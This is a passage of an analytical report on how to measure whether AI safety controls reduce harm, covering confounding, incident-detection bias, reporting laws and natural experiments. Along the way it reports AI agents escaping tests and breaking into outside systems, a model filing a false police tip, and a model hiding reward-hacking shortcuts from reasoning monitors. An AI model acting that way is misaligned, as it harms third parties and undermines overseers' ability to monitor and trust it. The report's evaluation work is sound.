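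The method removes only what stays constant. A new head of security may buy the monitoring tool and fix ten other things in the same year, and β will include the effect of those fixes too. A useless tool can also look effective if firms buy it after an unlucky year, because their incident rate would probably have fallen anyway. Suppose 1,000 identical firms each have a 10 per cent chance of an incident every year. In 2025 about 100 of them have one, and those 100 buy a useless tool in January 2026. About ten of them have an incident that year. Their rate has fallen from 100 to 10 per cent, while the rate among the other 900 firms has risen from zero to 10 per cent.

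### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

Sensitivity analysis takes a different approach. The researcher accepts that an unrecorded factor may exist and asks how strong it would need to be to explain the result. One common measure is the E-value. If the incident rate without the control is RR times the rate with it, then

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the example of the useless tool, RR is 17/8, or 2.125, so E is 2.125 + √(2.125 × 1.125), which is about 3.7. To account for the whole difference, a hidden factor would have to be at least 3.7 times as common among firms without the tool as among firms with it, and it would have to multiply the risk of an incident by at least 3.7. If either link were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

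Immaturity is strong enough in both respects. Among firms without the tool, 80 per cent are immature, compared with 20 per cent of those with it, and immaturity raises the risk of an incident from 5 to 20 per cent, so both ratios are 4. A reader who saw only the totals would know not to trust the 53 per cent reduction if they believed that badly run firms might be four times as common among non-adopters and have four times as many incidents.

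By the same formula, Marsh's ratio of 1.44 for multi-factor login has an E-value of only 2.2, so fairly ordinary differences in management could explain it. Its ratio of 5.58 for hardening has an E-value of 10.6, which makes it much harder to attribute to maturity. However, the E-value doesn't account for other problems, such as a vague survey question. Readers must also judge for themselves whether a factor of the required strength exists, and they can get this badly wrong.

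### Checking adjustment against experiments

The best way to test whether adjustment works is to compare its results with those of a randomised experiment on the same intervention. Researchers do not appear to have done this for AI safety controls, but they have for workplace health programmes and online advertising.

For *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif ran a wellness programme at the University of Illinois, with health screening, a questionnaire about habits, and classes. They recruited 4,834 employees, randomly chose 3,300 to be offered the programme, and excluded the other 1,534 from it. They could then estimate the programme's effect by using the random draw, or by ignoring it and comparing employees who took part with those who declined the offer, as most earlier studies of such programmes had done.

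| First-year outcome | Participants v non-participants | The same, after adjustment | Experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical spending per month | −$137 | −$104 | +$52 |
| Chance of leaving the job | −8.0 points | −6.3 points | −2.3 points |
| Chance of entering a local running event | +5.9 points | +2.4 points | −1.1 points |
| Visits to the campus gym per year | +3.5 days | +2.2 days | +0.8 days |

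None of the four experimental results is statistically distinguishable from zero. Without the random draw, the programme would have appeared to save about $100 per participant each month, out of average spending of $576. Adjusting for a large set of variables, including health habits and earlier medical spending, removed only about a quarter of the apparent saving. The adjusted figure lies outside the experiment's 99 per cent confidence interval.

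A negative control would have signalled a problem, because future participants already spent $1,384 less than the others in the year before the programme began. That is $115 a month, most of the $137 monthly difference that the simple comparison attributes to the programme.

Jones, Molitor and Reif reported that regression gave the wrong answer on their own data, even with a comprehensive set of control variables. They were replying to a critic who argued that regression is better than randomised trials for evaluating wellness programmes. Selection is probably not the only reason the earlier literature was so favourable. The Illinois results rule out 94 of 112 earlier estimates for medical spending and absence from work, including 21 of the 22 that came from randomised trials. Jones and colleagues also suspect publication bias, since studies without a clear saving seem to have been only a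 third as likely to be published.

*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) reports larger comparisons, from 15 advertising campaigns in which Facebook had randomly barred some users from seeing the ad. The difference between the barred users and the rest gives the true "lift", the percentage by which the ad raised purchases among people who saw it. The researchers then set the barred group aside and tried to estimate the lift by comparing the remaining users who happened to see the ad with those who did not. The adjusted figures below come from grouping users with a similar estimated chance of seeing the ad and comparing purchases within each group.

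| Campaign | Lift, simple comparison | Lift, after adjustment | Lift, experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 392% | 7% | 9% |
| 4 | 316% | 99% | 73% |
| 1 | 217% | 94% | 30% |
| 15 | 126% | −13% | 2% |
| 9 | 4,074% | 1,724% | 2% |

Adjustment nearly always moved the estimate in the right direction. It brought the estimate very close to the true effect in campaign 11 but overcorrected in campaign 15. In half of the campaigns that measured purchases, the estimates were consistently wrong by more than a factor of three. Without an experiment, an advertiser could not have known which estimates were accurate.

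Campaign 9 also shows why relying on a sensitivity analysis is risky. A lift of 1,724 per cent means people who saw the ad bought about 18 times as often as comparable people who did not, which gives an E-value of about 36. Most readers would have dismissed a hidden factor that strong as implausible. In the researchers' sensitivity analysis, a missing factor needed five to ten times the explanatory power of everything they had recorded to explain the result. Yet the experiment found almost no lift. Only 6.6 per cent of the targeted users saw the ad, and Gordon and colleagues suspect that Facebook's system had picked out the few who were most likely to buy anyway.

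More data and better methods made the estimates more accurate, but they were still far too high. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the exercise with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 facts about each user. They used propensity scores and a newer technique, double machine learning, in which one model predicts who will see the ad and another predicts who will buy. For purchases and similar outcomes, the median lift was 5 per cent in the experiments, 24 per cent with double machine learning and 64 per cent with propensity scores. For earlier steps, such as viewing a page, the three figures were 29, 83 and 173 per cent.

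Advertising is a harsh test of statistical adjustment because Facebook's software selects people partly for their predicted response, whereas no algorithm assigns safety controls to the firms that need them least. Gordon and colleagues (2018) point out that modern adjustment methods do reproduce the experimental result in a well-known dataset on job training. But few people who study safety controls have anything like 5,000 facts about each firm. In the 2022 paper, the researchers blame missing data more than faulty models, because Facebook does not keep the details of the auctions that decide who sees an ad. For a safety control, the equivalent details are why a firm adopted it and what else the firm changed at the time, which a yes-or-no questionnaire does not record.

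### When a correlation is enough to act on

Woods and Seymour accept that few of the studies they reviewed were designed to test causes, but they think people can take the objection that correlation is not causation too far. They argue that correlations backed by technical understanding are a reliable guide. Prompt security updates and a smaller attack surface rank near the top in study after study, and the technical reason is clear, since attackers cannot use a hole that someone has closed.

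I find this convincing for security updates, though neither consistency nor a plausible mechanism is enough. Studies of wellness programmes were consistent too, and a widely cited review of them found that medical costs fell by $3.27 for every dollar spent. If healthier employees are more likely to sign up at most workplaces, many studies will share the same bias and so agree with one another. The programmes also had a plausible mechanism, since exercise improves health and earlier experiments had shown that payments can get people to exercise. In Illinois, the mechanism failed at an early step, because the programme did not measurably increase gym visits.

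An account of how a control reduces harm is more convincing when it has few steps and somebody has tested them. A technician can confirm that an update closes a security hole, which leaves only the question of how often attackers would have used it. Similarly, an AI agent without permission to delete a database cannot delete the data by that route. A company's statement of responsible-AI principles has to change what managers decide, then what engineers build, and then what the system does before it can reduce harm. If surveys found 30 per cent fewer incidents both among firms that restrict agents' permissions and among firms that publish principles, the figure for permissions would deserve more trust.

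If we know how a control works, we can usually predict the direction of its effect but not the size. The direction is enough to justify a control that takes little effort, such as a setting that a firm can switch on in an afternoon. Choosing between two controls that need substantial resources requires comparing the sizes of their effects, and confounding can easily make the less effective one look better.

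Looking at which kinds of harm are less common can also help separate a control's effect from that of good management. Multi-factor login should reduce break-ins with stolen passwords but not break-ins through unpatched servers, whereas a well-run firm should have fewer of both. Insurers that record how each attacker got in could check this with the claims data they already hold.

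## Incident reports and companies' own monitoring data

Few confirmed AI losses have reached insurers, but journalists, regulators and AI developers keep records of uninsured incidents. These records include an incident only if somebody notices and reports it. A safety control can change how often people notice and report incidents, as well as how many occur.

### Recorded incidents and true incidents

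Three quantities determine the size of any incident record:

recorded incidents = true incidents × share detected × share of detected incidents reported

Suppose 100 firms have a total of 10 incidents a year with their AI agents. They detect 5 and report 4 of those. The firms then install monitoring, which cuts actual incidents to 6 a year and lets them detect all 6.

| | Before monitoring | After monitoring | Ratio |
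| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True incidents | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Share detected | 50% | 100% | 2 |
| Share of detected incidents reported | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| Recorded incidents | 4 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

If monitoring cuts true incidents by 40 per cent but also doubles the share recorded, from 40 to 80 per cent, recorded incidents rise by 20 per cent. Anyone judging the monitoring by recorded incidents alone would conclude that it was harmful. The ratio of recorded incidents after monitoring to those before is 1.2, and dividing it by 2 to correct for the doubled detection gives the true ratio of 0.6. But evaluators can make this correction only if they know how much detection improved, which firms seldom measure.

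The error can also make a useless control look effective. Suppose a firm bans unapproved AI tools and its employees keep using them on their own phones. True incidents stay at 8, but the firm now detects a quarter of them instead of half. Recorded incidents fall from 4 to 2, so the ban appears to have halved the problem.

Some controls both prevent and detect incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects a model trying to break out of a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Before the classifier was added, attempts were found only if somebody later searched the transcripts (the logs of what a model wrote and did), so the number of alerts after the change can't be compared with the number of incidents recorded before it. A fairer comparison would use the same search to count completed break-outs in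 both periods.

### Collections built from news reports

The best-known public records rely on news reports. The AI Incident Database groups reports by the incident they describe, and the OECD runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles. Both are useful for learning what can go wrong, but they include only incidents that journalists have covered. If a chatbot persuades someone to stop taking a medicine and the person tells nobody, neither will record it.

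The number of reports about an incident is a poor guide to its seriousness. In the AI Incident Database, a 2017 entry on hackers who broke Apple's Face ID has 24 reports, and a 2016 entry on a video game whose AI made it unbalanced has 11. A September 2026 entry has only three, though it covers 53 reported instances of OpenAI agents posting ChatGPT users' images to outside websites.

Those 53 instances also count as one entry. A control that cut them to 5 would not change the number of incidents, so researchers who use these collections have to decide what to count before they look for a trend.

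### Legal reporting duties

A legal duty to report should raise the share of detected incidents that get reported. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes this duty on developers of the most advanced models. The law's text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports. Large developers must send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

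In its first big test, the law did not require a report. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A state official told a legislative hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, since the law mostly covers incidents outside evaluations. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

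An empty register under SB 53 could therefore mean that no serious incidents happened, that they fell outside the law's definition, or that companies did not report them. Outsiders cannot check, because the law exempts the reports from public records requests. The office is due to publish annual summaries from January 2027, with the incidents anonymised and aggregated.

Even a full register would provide little evidence of which controls work. The law requires the reporting form to cover the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. It does not require the form to cover which safeguards were in place or which failed. The office could easily add those two questions, which would make the reports far more useful for judging controls.

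*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. It says California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A state report in November went further, recommending wider incident reporting together with mandatory safety standards and independent testing, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

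If the standards and the wider reporting start on the same day, recorded incidents will probably rise just as the standards take effect, and critics could say the standards had failed. If the state widened the reporting a year earlier, it would have a year of counts under the new definition to compare with the counts after the standards began.

The EU's AI Act similarly requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. No public count of these reports appears to exist, so they have not yet added to the evidence on any control.

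### Crashes without miles

For comparison, the United States has a longer-running reporting duty for automated driving. Since 2021, the road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes that happen while an automated system is driving or assisting the driver. NHTSA has received thousands of reports, but like most incident records, they don't include how much people used the system, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

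The first release, in June 2022, contained 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance. Teslas accounted for 273 of them and Hondas for 90. The Associated Press reported at the time that about 830,000 Teslas and 6 million Hondas on American roads had such systems. That is 33 crashes per 100,000 Teslas and 1.5 per 100,000 Hondas, so Teslas had about three times as many crashes as Hondas but about 22 times as many per car.

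Much of that 22-fold difference could be detection bias. Teslas send crash data to the manufacturer automatically, whereas Honda relied on what customers told it. Drivers may also use one system for a much larger share of their driving than the other. NHTSA warned that the data were not adjusted for the number of vehicles or the distance they travelled, and that manufacturers differ widely in how they learn of crashes.

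The share of incidents that are reported can also change. In 2025 NHTSA narrowed its crash-reporting order. For example, it dropped some driver-assistance crashes whose main consequence was a towed car. A manufacturer that installed a new safety feature that summer would have seen its reported crash count fall whether or not the feature worked.

For AI models, the right denominator is often unclear. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In a later assessment, Anthropic said it had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. It then found a fourth incident and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds.

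Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 2 per 100,000, while four in 481 million is less than 1 per 100 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, though the models' behaviour is the same in both. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no chance to attack anyone, so the smaller set is the better denominator for the risk in such tests. The number of incidents also depends on how runs are grouped, because one of the four incidents consisted of four separate runs against the same target.

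### How long an incident can go unnoticed

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the tip form, writing that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site's records show the tip marked as spam, and that nobody forwarded it to the police.

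ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the incident. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline does not limit that period, because it starts only when the developer discovers an incident. If the law had covered this incident, Anthropic would have met the deadline with six days to spare. Developers can comply just as easily if they search their logs once a year instead of every night.

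A delay in detection makes recent months look safer than they were. Suppose a developer's models cause 10 incidents every month. Staff find 3 in the month they happen, 3 more in the following month and the last 4 in the month after that. At the end of September, the developer's records look like this:

| Month of the incident | True incidents | Found by the end of September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July | 10 | 10 |
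| August | 10 | 6 |
| September | 10 | 3 |

A useless control introduced on 1 August would appear to have cut incidents by 40 per cent in its first month and 70 per cent in its second. The developer can avoid this mistake by comparing each month's count after the same amount of time has passed. For example, if it counts only incidents found in the month they happened, every month has 3 incidents.

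Real delays can be longer than this. The fourth break-in that Anthropic found happened in January 2026, but the company didn't identify it until August, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigator. Its first search had missed that whole set of transcripts.

Victims do not reliably detect the incidents that companies' monitoring misses. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in the site's records but did not know about it. Hugging Face noticed its intruder quickly, but that attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions. KQED reports that Hugging Face disclosed the breach days before OpenAI said its own models were responsible. Incidents that involve a lot of activity are more likely to be found, so a control that stops only those will look more effective in the records than it is.

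The Philadelphia report is still good evidence of how the control failed. Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give personal details or send anything destructive, but it hadn't forbidden submitting forms. A developer who reads the report can add that to its own list of prohibited actions, though a single incident cannot show how often such instructions work.

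Voluntary disclosures also provide no basis for ranking developers. According to Fortune, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts its cases into four categories, calls their impact minimal and withholds the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request. A number of reports cannot be compared with a number of categories, and each company chose what to look for and what to publish.

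### Reductions that developers publish

Developers also use their own data to claim that a control has worked. In October 2025 OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that an update had reduced unsatisfactory responses to users in distress by 65 to 80 per cent. The update covered conversations about suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. More than 170 clinicians helped define a good response, write examples and grade results.

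The post contains three sets of comparisons, and the size of the improvement varies a good deal between them.

| Conversations | Who graded the responses | Compared with | Fall in unsatisfactory responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recent real use | OpenAI, by its own estimate | The model before the update | 65–80% |
| Difficult conversations, about 1,800 responses | Clinicians | GPT-4o, an older model | 39–52% |
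| Difficult test conversations | Automated grader | The model before the update | 61–94% |

The last row comes from OpenAI's compliance scores. On suicide and self-harm, for instance, compliance rose from 77 to 91 per cent, so failures fell from 23 to 9 per cent.

The clinicians, the only graders who were neither software nor OpenAI staff, found the smallest reductions. They used a different model as the baseline, so their results do not prove that the other figures are inflated. Outsiders are least able to check the 65 to 80 per cent figure that OpenAI put at the top of the post, because it depends on private conversations. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so what counts as a failure is partly a matter of judgement.

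All three rows measure what the chatbot wrote. OpenAI did not report whether users in distress were safer afterwards, for example whether they contacted a crisis line or hurt themselves. Better responses may well help, but a compliant message with a helpline number gets the same score whether the user calls the number or closes the window and asks another chatbot.

Monitoring figures are less reliable when the events they count are rare, as OpenAI acknowledged. It estimated that 0.05 per cent of messages contained signs of suicidal thinking, which is 500 in a million. Suppose a classifier finds 450 of those 500 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It flags about 10,400 messages, nearly all of them by mistake. If engineers then halve the rate of wrong flags, the total drops to about 5,400. A chart of flagged messages would show a fall of almost half, even though the number of messages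 with signs of suicidal thinking had not changed.

In 2026, Anthropic reported a comparable reduction in its models' harmful behaviour in cybersecurity tests. It rebuilt a badly configured exercise in which a model could succeed only by attacking systems outside the task. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent. Anthropic built the test and reported the results itself. It interpreted the results cautiously because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Nobody knows whether their rate would be higher or lower on the real internet.

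Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the three earlier break-ins. Its new blocking monitors caught such behaviour reliably. But monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, which worried the company most, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The blocking monitors' success is weaker evidence if engineers designed them with these incidents in mind. A fairer test would use incidents that the designers had never seen.

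### When a control changes the measurement

Developers often watch for misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, the notes it makes while working on a task, so a control can appear to work without changing what the model does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which this happened, in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning, and Google measured the effect on shortcuts, which are ways to earn a high score without doing the task properly.

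Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent. A developer who monitored only the reasoning could have reported that as a large safety improvement.

The model was still taking shortcuts. Google found that signs of shortcuts in the model's actual solutions rose by 26 per cent over the same training, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Assume that the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, from 100 to 126. The changes then look roughly like this:

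| | Start of training | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned would record a fall of about 10 per cent, even though the total number of shortcuts rose by a quarter and the number the model didn't mention quadrupled. The 61 per cent fall is larger because it measures how often words about shortcuts appeared, and the model could mention a shortcut more briefly or in different words.

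Google had some evidence that the training pressure on the reasoning was the cause. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The percentages come from a small run that was not used in any product, so they may not carry over to other models. The result is still a good reason to distrust any reduction that a developer measures in the same text that its training acts on. Google detected the problem only because it also measured the solutions themselves.

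If a company bans accounts whose messages contain certain words, some users will learn to avoid those words. The number of flagged messages would fall, but the company would need another measure, such as a review of randomly chosen conversations, to tell whether misuse had fallen too.

### What outside access to logs would repair

Independent reviewers with access to a developer's logs could estimate the share of incidents the developer misses. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of a million conversations, and reviewers confirm that 500 of them were harmful. The reviewers also read a random sample of 5,000 from the 999,000 conversations the monitor passed, and find 2 harmful ones. That suggests the monitor missed about 400 harmful conversations and caught roughly 500 out of 900, or 56 per cent.

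With only 2 cases in the sample, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 1,400, and the reviewers would have to read many more conversations to narrow that range. But if they repeated the exercise with the same definition of harm after the developer changed a safeguard, they could see whether the number of incidents had fallen or only the number detected.

Another method estimates the total number of incidents by comparing two independent searches. If one search finds 40 incidents, another finds 30, and 20 appear in both, the second search has caught half of what the first one found. It has probably caught about half of all incidents, which puts the total near 60. This works only if the two searches don't tend to miss the same incidents. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found the same four break-ins as its earlier search and no others as severe, which is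 reassuring. But both searches relied on AI to read transcripts, and a second AI reader may well miss the same incidents as the first.

The value of an outside investigation as evidence depends heavily on how much access the reviewers get. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigate. Mission Local reports that they could examine only an 18-day window, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity well before it, in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to investigate how effective its safeguards had been. Their report was therefore informative about the agents but provided almost no evidence about the controls.

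Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information, for an initial eight weeks. To estimate the effect of a safeguard, reviewers would also need to know when the developer changed it, which conversations it covered and how many conversations there were in total. Those facts would supply the missing denominator, and a developer could publish them without revealing any conversations.

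A company's logs cover only what users do on its own service. Reviewers could use them to establish that a chatbot gave fewer dangerous answers to teenagers after a change, but not what the teenagers did next or whether they moved to another service. To find out, someone would have to ask the teenagers or, with their consent, link their accounts to their medical records.

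## Natural experiments

In a natural experiment, a law or a company gives a safety control to some people and not to others for reasons unrelated to their risk, and researchers do not arrange the change. Researchers can then compare harm with and without the control in hospital records, police files or surveys, which also cover what people do after they stop using a company's service.

### Three designs and one example

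Suppose that on 1 January a country bars under-18s from companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner. Researchers count hospital visits for self-harm per 100,000 people of each age.

| | Year before the rule | Year after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17-year-olds (barred) | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| 18-year-olds (not barred) | 60 | 54 | −6 |

Visits fell by 6 even among 18-year-olds, who could still use the chatbots, so something other than the rule was probably reducing visits at both ages. A before-and-after comparison uses only the top row, so it would count the whole fall of 10 as the rule's effect.

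Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the group without the control from the change in the group with it:

effect = (40 − 50) − (54 − 60) = −4

This estimate is correct only if visits among 17-year-olds would also have fallen by 6 without the rule. This assumption, which economists call parallel trends, allows the groups to start at different levels. Researchers usually check whether visits in both groups changed by the same amount in earlier years, though this cannot rule out a new influence that reached only one group in January. The result also depends on whether changes are compared in numbers of visits or in percentages. Visits among 18-year-olds fell by 10 per cent. If visits among 17-year-olds would also have fallen by 10 per cent without the rule, they would have reached 45, which makes the effect −5.

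A cut-off design, or regression discontinuity, compares people just on either side of a threshold. In the year after the rule, 17-year-olds as a group had 14 fewer visits than 18-year-olds, but a gap of 10 existed before the rule because risk rises with age in this example. People a few weeks under 18 and people a few weeks over 18 differ much less. If risk rises steadily with age, the rate is 45 just before the eighteenth birthday and 49 just after, so the estimated effect of the rule is 4.

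The same method works for a law that covers only platforms above a certain size, if enough platforms are near the threshold. It fails if platforms stay small to avoid the law, or if teenagers lie about their age. Other things also change at 18, such as the right to buy alcohol, so researchers should check whether outcomes already jumped at that age before the rule took effect. An effect measured at 18 is also weak evidence of the effect on 13-year-olds.

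### What spoils a natural experiment

Companies and lawmakers tend to act after a spike in harm, and spikes often subside by themselves. In a before-and-after comparison, that decline looks like an effect of the control, so even a useless tool seems effective if firms buy it after an unlucky year. A spike also violates the parallel trends assumption, because harm would have fallen faster in the group that had the spike than in the other group even without the control.

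Bad publicity usually brings several changes at once, such as a filter, a price rise and a police investigation, so if harm then falls, researchers cannot tell how much each change contributed.

Displacement can make difference-in-differences less accurate than a simple before-and-after comparison. If a filter drives 20 abusive users from one service to another that serves as the comparison group, the number of abusive users falls by 20 on the first service and rises by 20 on the second. The estimated effect is −40, although the total has not changed.

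### The 40 per cent fall after Autosteer

A well-known before-and-after figure comes from driving, a comparison case here. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a lorry in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated and found no defect. *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the NHTSA report that closed the case, also stated that Teslas' crash rate "dropped by almost 40 percent" after the company installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. The rate was the number of crashes in which an airbag opened per mile driven, for 43,781 cars. Fortune (2017) wrote that the data supported Elon Musk's claims that Autopilot was preventing accidents and saving lives.

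The agency did not publish the crash or mileage data. Quality Control Systems, a research firm in Maryland, requested the data in February 2017 and sued four months later. The agency refused to release it because it said disclosure was likely to cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm", and released it only in November 2018, after a court ruled against the agency.

Quality Control Systems' *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) reconstructed the calculation. NHTSA had counted 86 crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer and 192 in 235.9 million miles after it. The crash rate fell by 39 per cent, from 1.33 to 0.81 per million miles, which is too large a difference to be due to chance.

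The error was in the mileage data. The agency had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed. Tesla instead supplied the last reading before installation and the next reading after it, and for many cars one or both were missing. The agency counted the missing miles as zero.

| Mileage readings around installation | Cars | Crashes before | Miles before (millions) | Crashes after | Miles after (millions) |
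| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact mileage known | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| One before and one after, with a gap | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only one after | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| None (treated as installed before sale) | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |

The cars in the bottom two rows added 18 crashes to the "before" total but no miles. Leaving out only those 18 crashes shrinks the fall from 39 to about 22 per cent.

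The 8,881 cars with a gap between readings drove about 59 million miles in that gap, 2.6 times the miles the agency counted for them before installation. The crash rate for these cars fell by 77 per cent if all the gap miles came after installation, but rose by about 60 per cent if they all came before. Nobody knows how the miles divide, but the gap was largest among cars with few recorded miles before installation, which suggests the agency missed a lot of driving without Autosteer.

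Only the 5,714 cars in the top row have complete mileage, and their crash rate rose by 59 per cent, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This is not good evidence that Autosteer causes crashes. These cars are 13 per cent of the total, and Quality Control Systems itself doubted the data, because cars that drove further had fewer crashes in its statistical model. The data also leave out cars that were destroyed in crashes before Tesla released Autosteer, which makes the period before Autosteer look safer than it was.

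Even with complete mileage data, the before-and-after comparison could not have isolated Autosteer's effect. Tesla had switched on automatic emergency braking and collision warnings before it released Autosteer, so some of the "before" miles lacked those features too. The agency could have used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in crash rates with that in Teslas of the same models and years that never had Autopilot. Insurance data that Quality Control Systems cites show a smaller effect, with 13 per cent fewer collision claims for Teslas with Autopilot enabled but no significant difference in injury claims.

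By May 2018 the agency was calling its own assessment "cursory". After the reanalysis, when the 40 per cent figure had been circulating for two years, the agency said it was "reviewing the report", according to Claims Journal (2019).

### Grok's image editing

Some AI controls have changed just as abruptly. In December 2025, growing numbers of users on the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. On 9 January 2026, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers (Nolan, 2026). Five days later, X announced that it would stop Grok from undressing real people (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

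The best measurement of the change comes from *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics. It reports that 53 per cent of 20,000 images that Grok made on X between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January the share was below 10 per cent.

Most of that fall came before X announced its block. AI Forensics infers that X had already introduced some safeguards, but the paywall may explain part of the fall, because it changed who was requesting images. Verified users, who are mostly paying subscribers, made 22 per cent of the images before 9 January and almost all of them afterwards. If 10 per cent of subscribers' images had always shown minimal attire, compared with 65 per cent of everyone else's, the overall share would have fallen from 53 per cent to 10 per cent when the paywall began, even without a filter. A difference that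 large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could still account for some of the fall. Comparing only subscribers' images before and after 9 January would remove this problem.

A share also doesn't show how many images there were. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, that covers the 11 days up to 9 January. The estimate extrapolates from a random sample of 20,000 images to the 4.6 million that Grok made. It shows the scale of the problem before the limits, but measuring their effect would require a matching count from the weeks after them.

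The limits were also a response to a spike, and any of several other events in the same fortnight could have reduced the number of requests. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, Musk warned users the next day that they would face consequences for illegal images, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January.

Users could also make images outside X. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate Grok app still made pictures without a subscription. AI Forensics found that on 20 January people could still use Grok to make sexualised images of individuals, and that xAI's own image tool produced far more explicit material than Grok had on X. Neither source reports how many users switched.

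X blocked the edits in some countries, including the UK, but comparing those countries with others would be a poor test of whether the block reduced harm. TechSpot (2026) cites tests by The Verge in which such edits still worked in the UK, and a user in an unblocked country can undress a photograph of someone in a blocked one.

All of these figures measure output rather than harm. A fall from 53 to 10 per cent is good evidence that Grok's public replies on X changed. To find out whether fewer people suffered, researchers would need to know how many different people the images showed, how far the images spread and what happened to those people afterwards.

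### Character.AI's exclusion of under-18s

Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters. After several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, the company announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, gives the same date. Neither source includes figures on the rule's results, not even a count of output like the one for Grok.

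Bloomberg's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) reported that Character.AI limited how long teenagers could chat in the weeks before the ban, so a comparison of early November with December would miss part of the effect. The company also introduced a new system for checking ages, which would have changed how many users it recorded as teenagers.

National health records would probably not reveal even a large effect. Suppose that 2 per cent of a country's 4 million 17-year-olds used the service, that they had the same risk of self-harm as other 17-year-olds, and that the ban halved the users' risk. At a yearly rate of 50 hospital visits for self-harm per 100,000, the national total would fall from 2,000 to 1,980. In most years, a total of that size varies by up to about 90 by chance alone.

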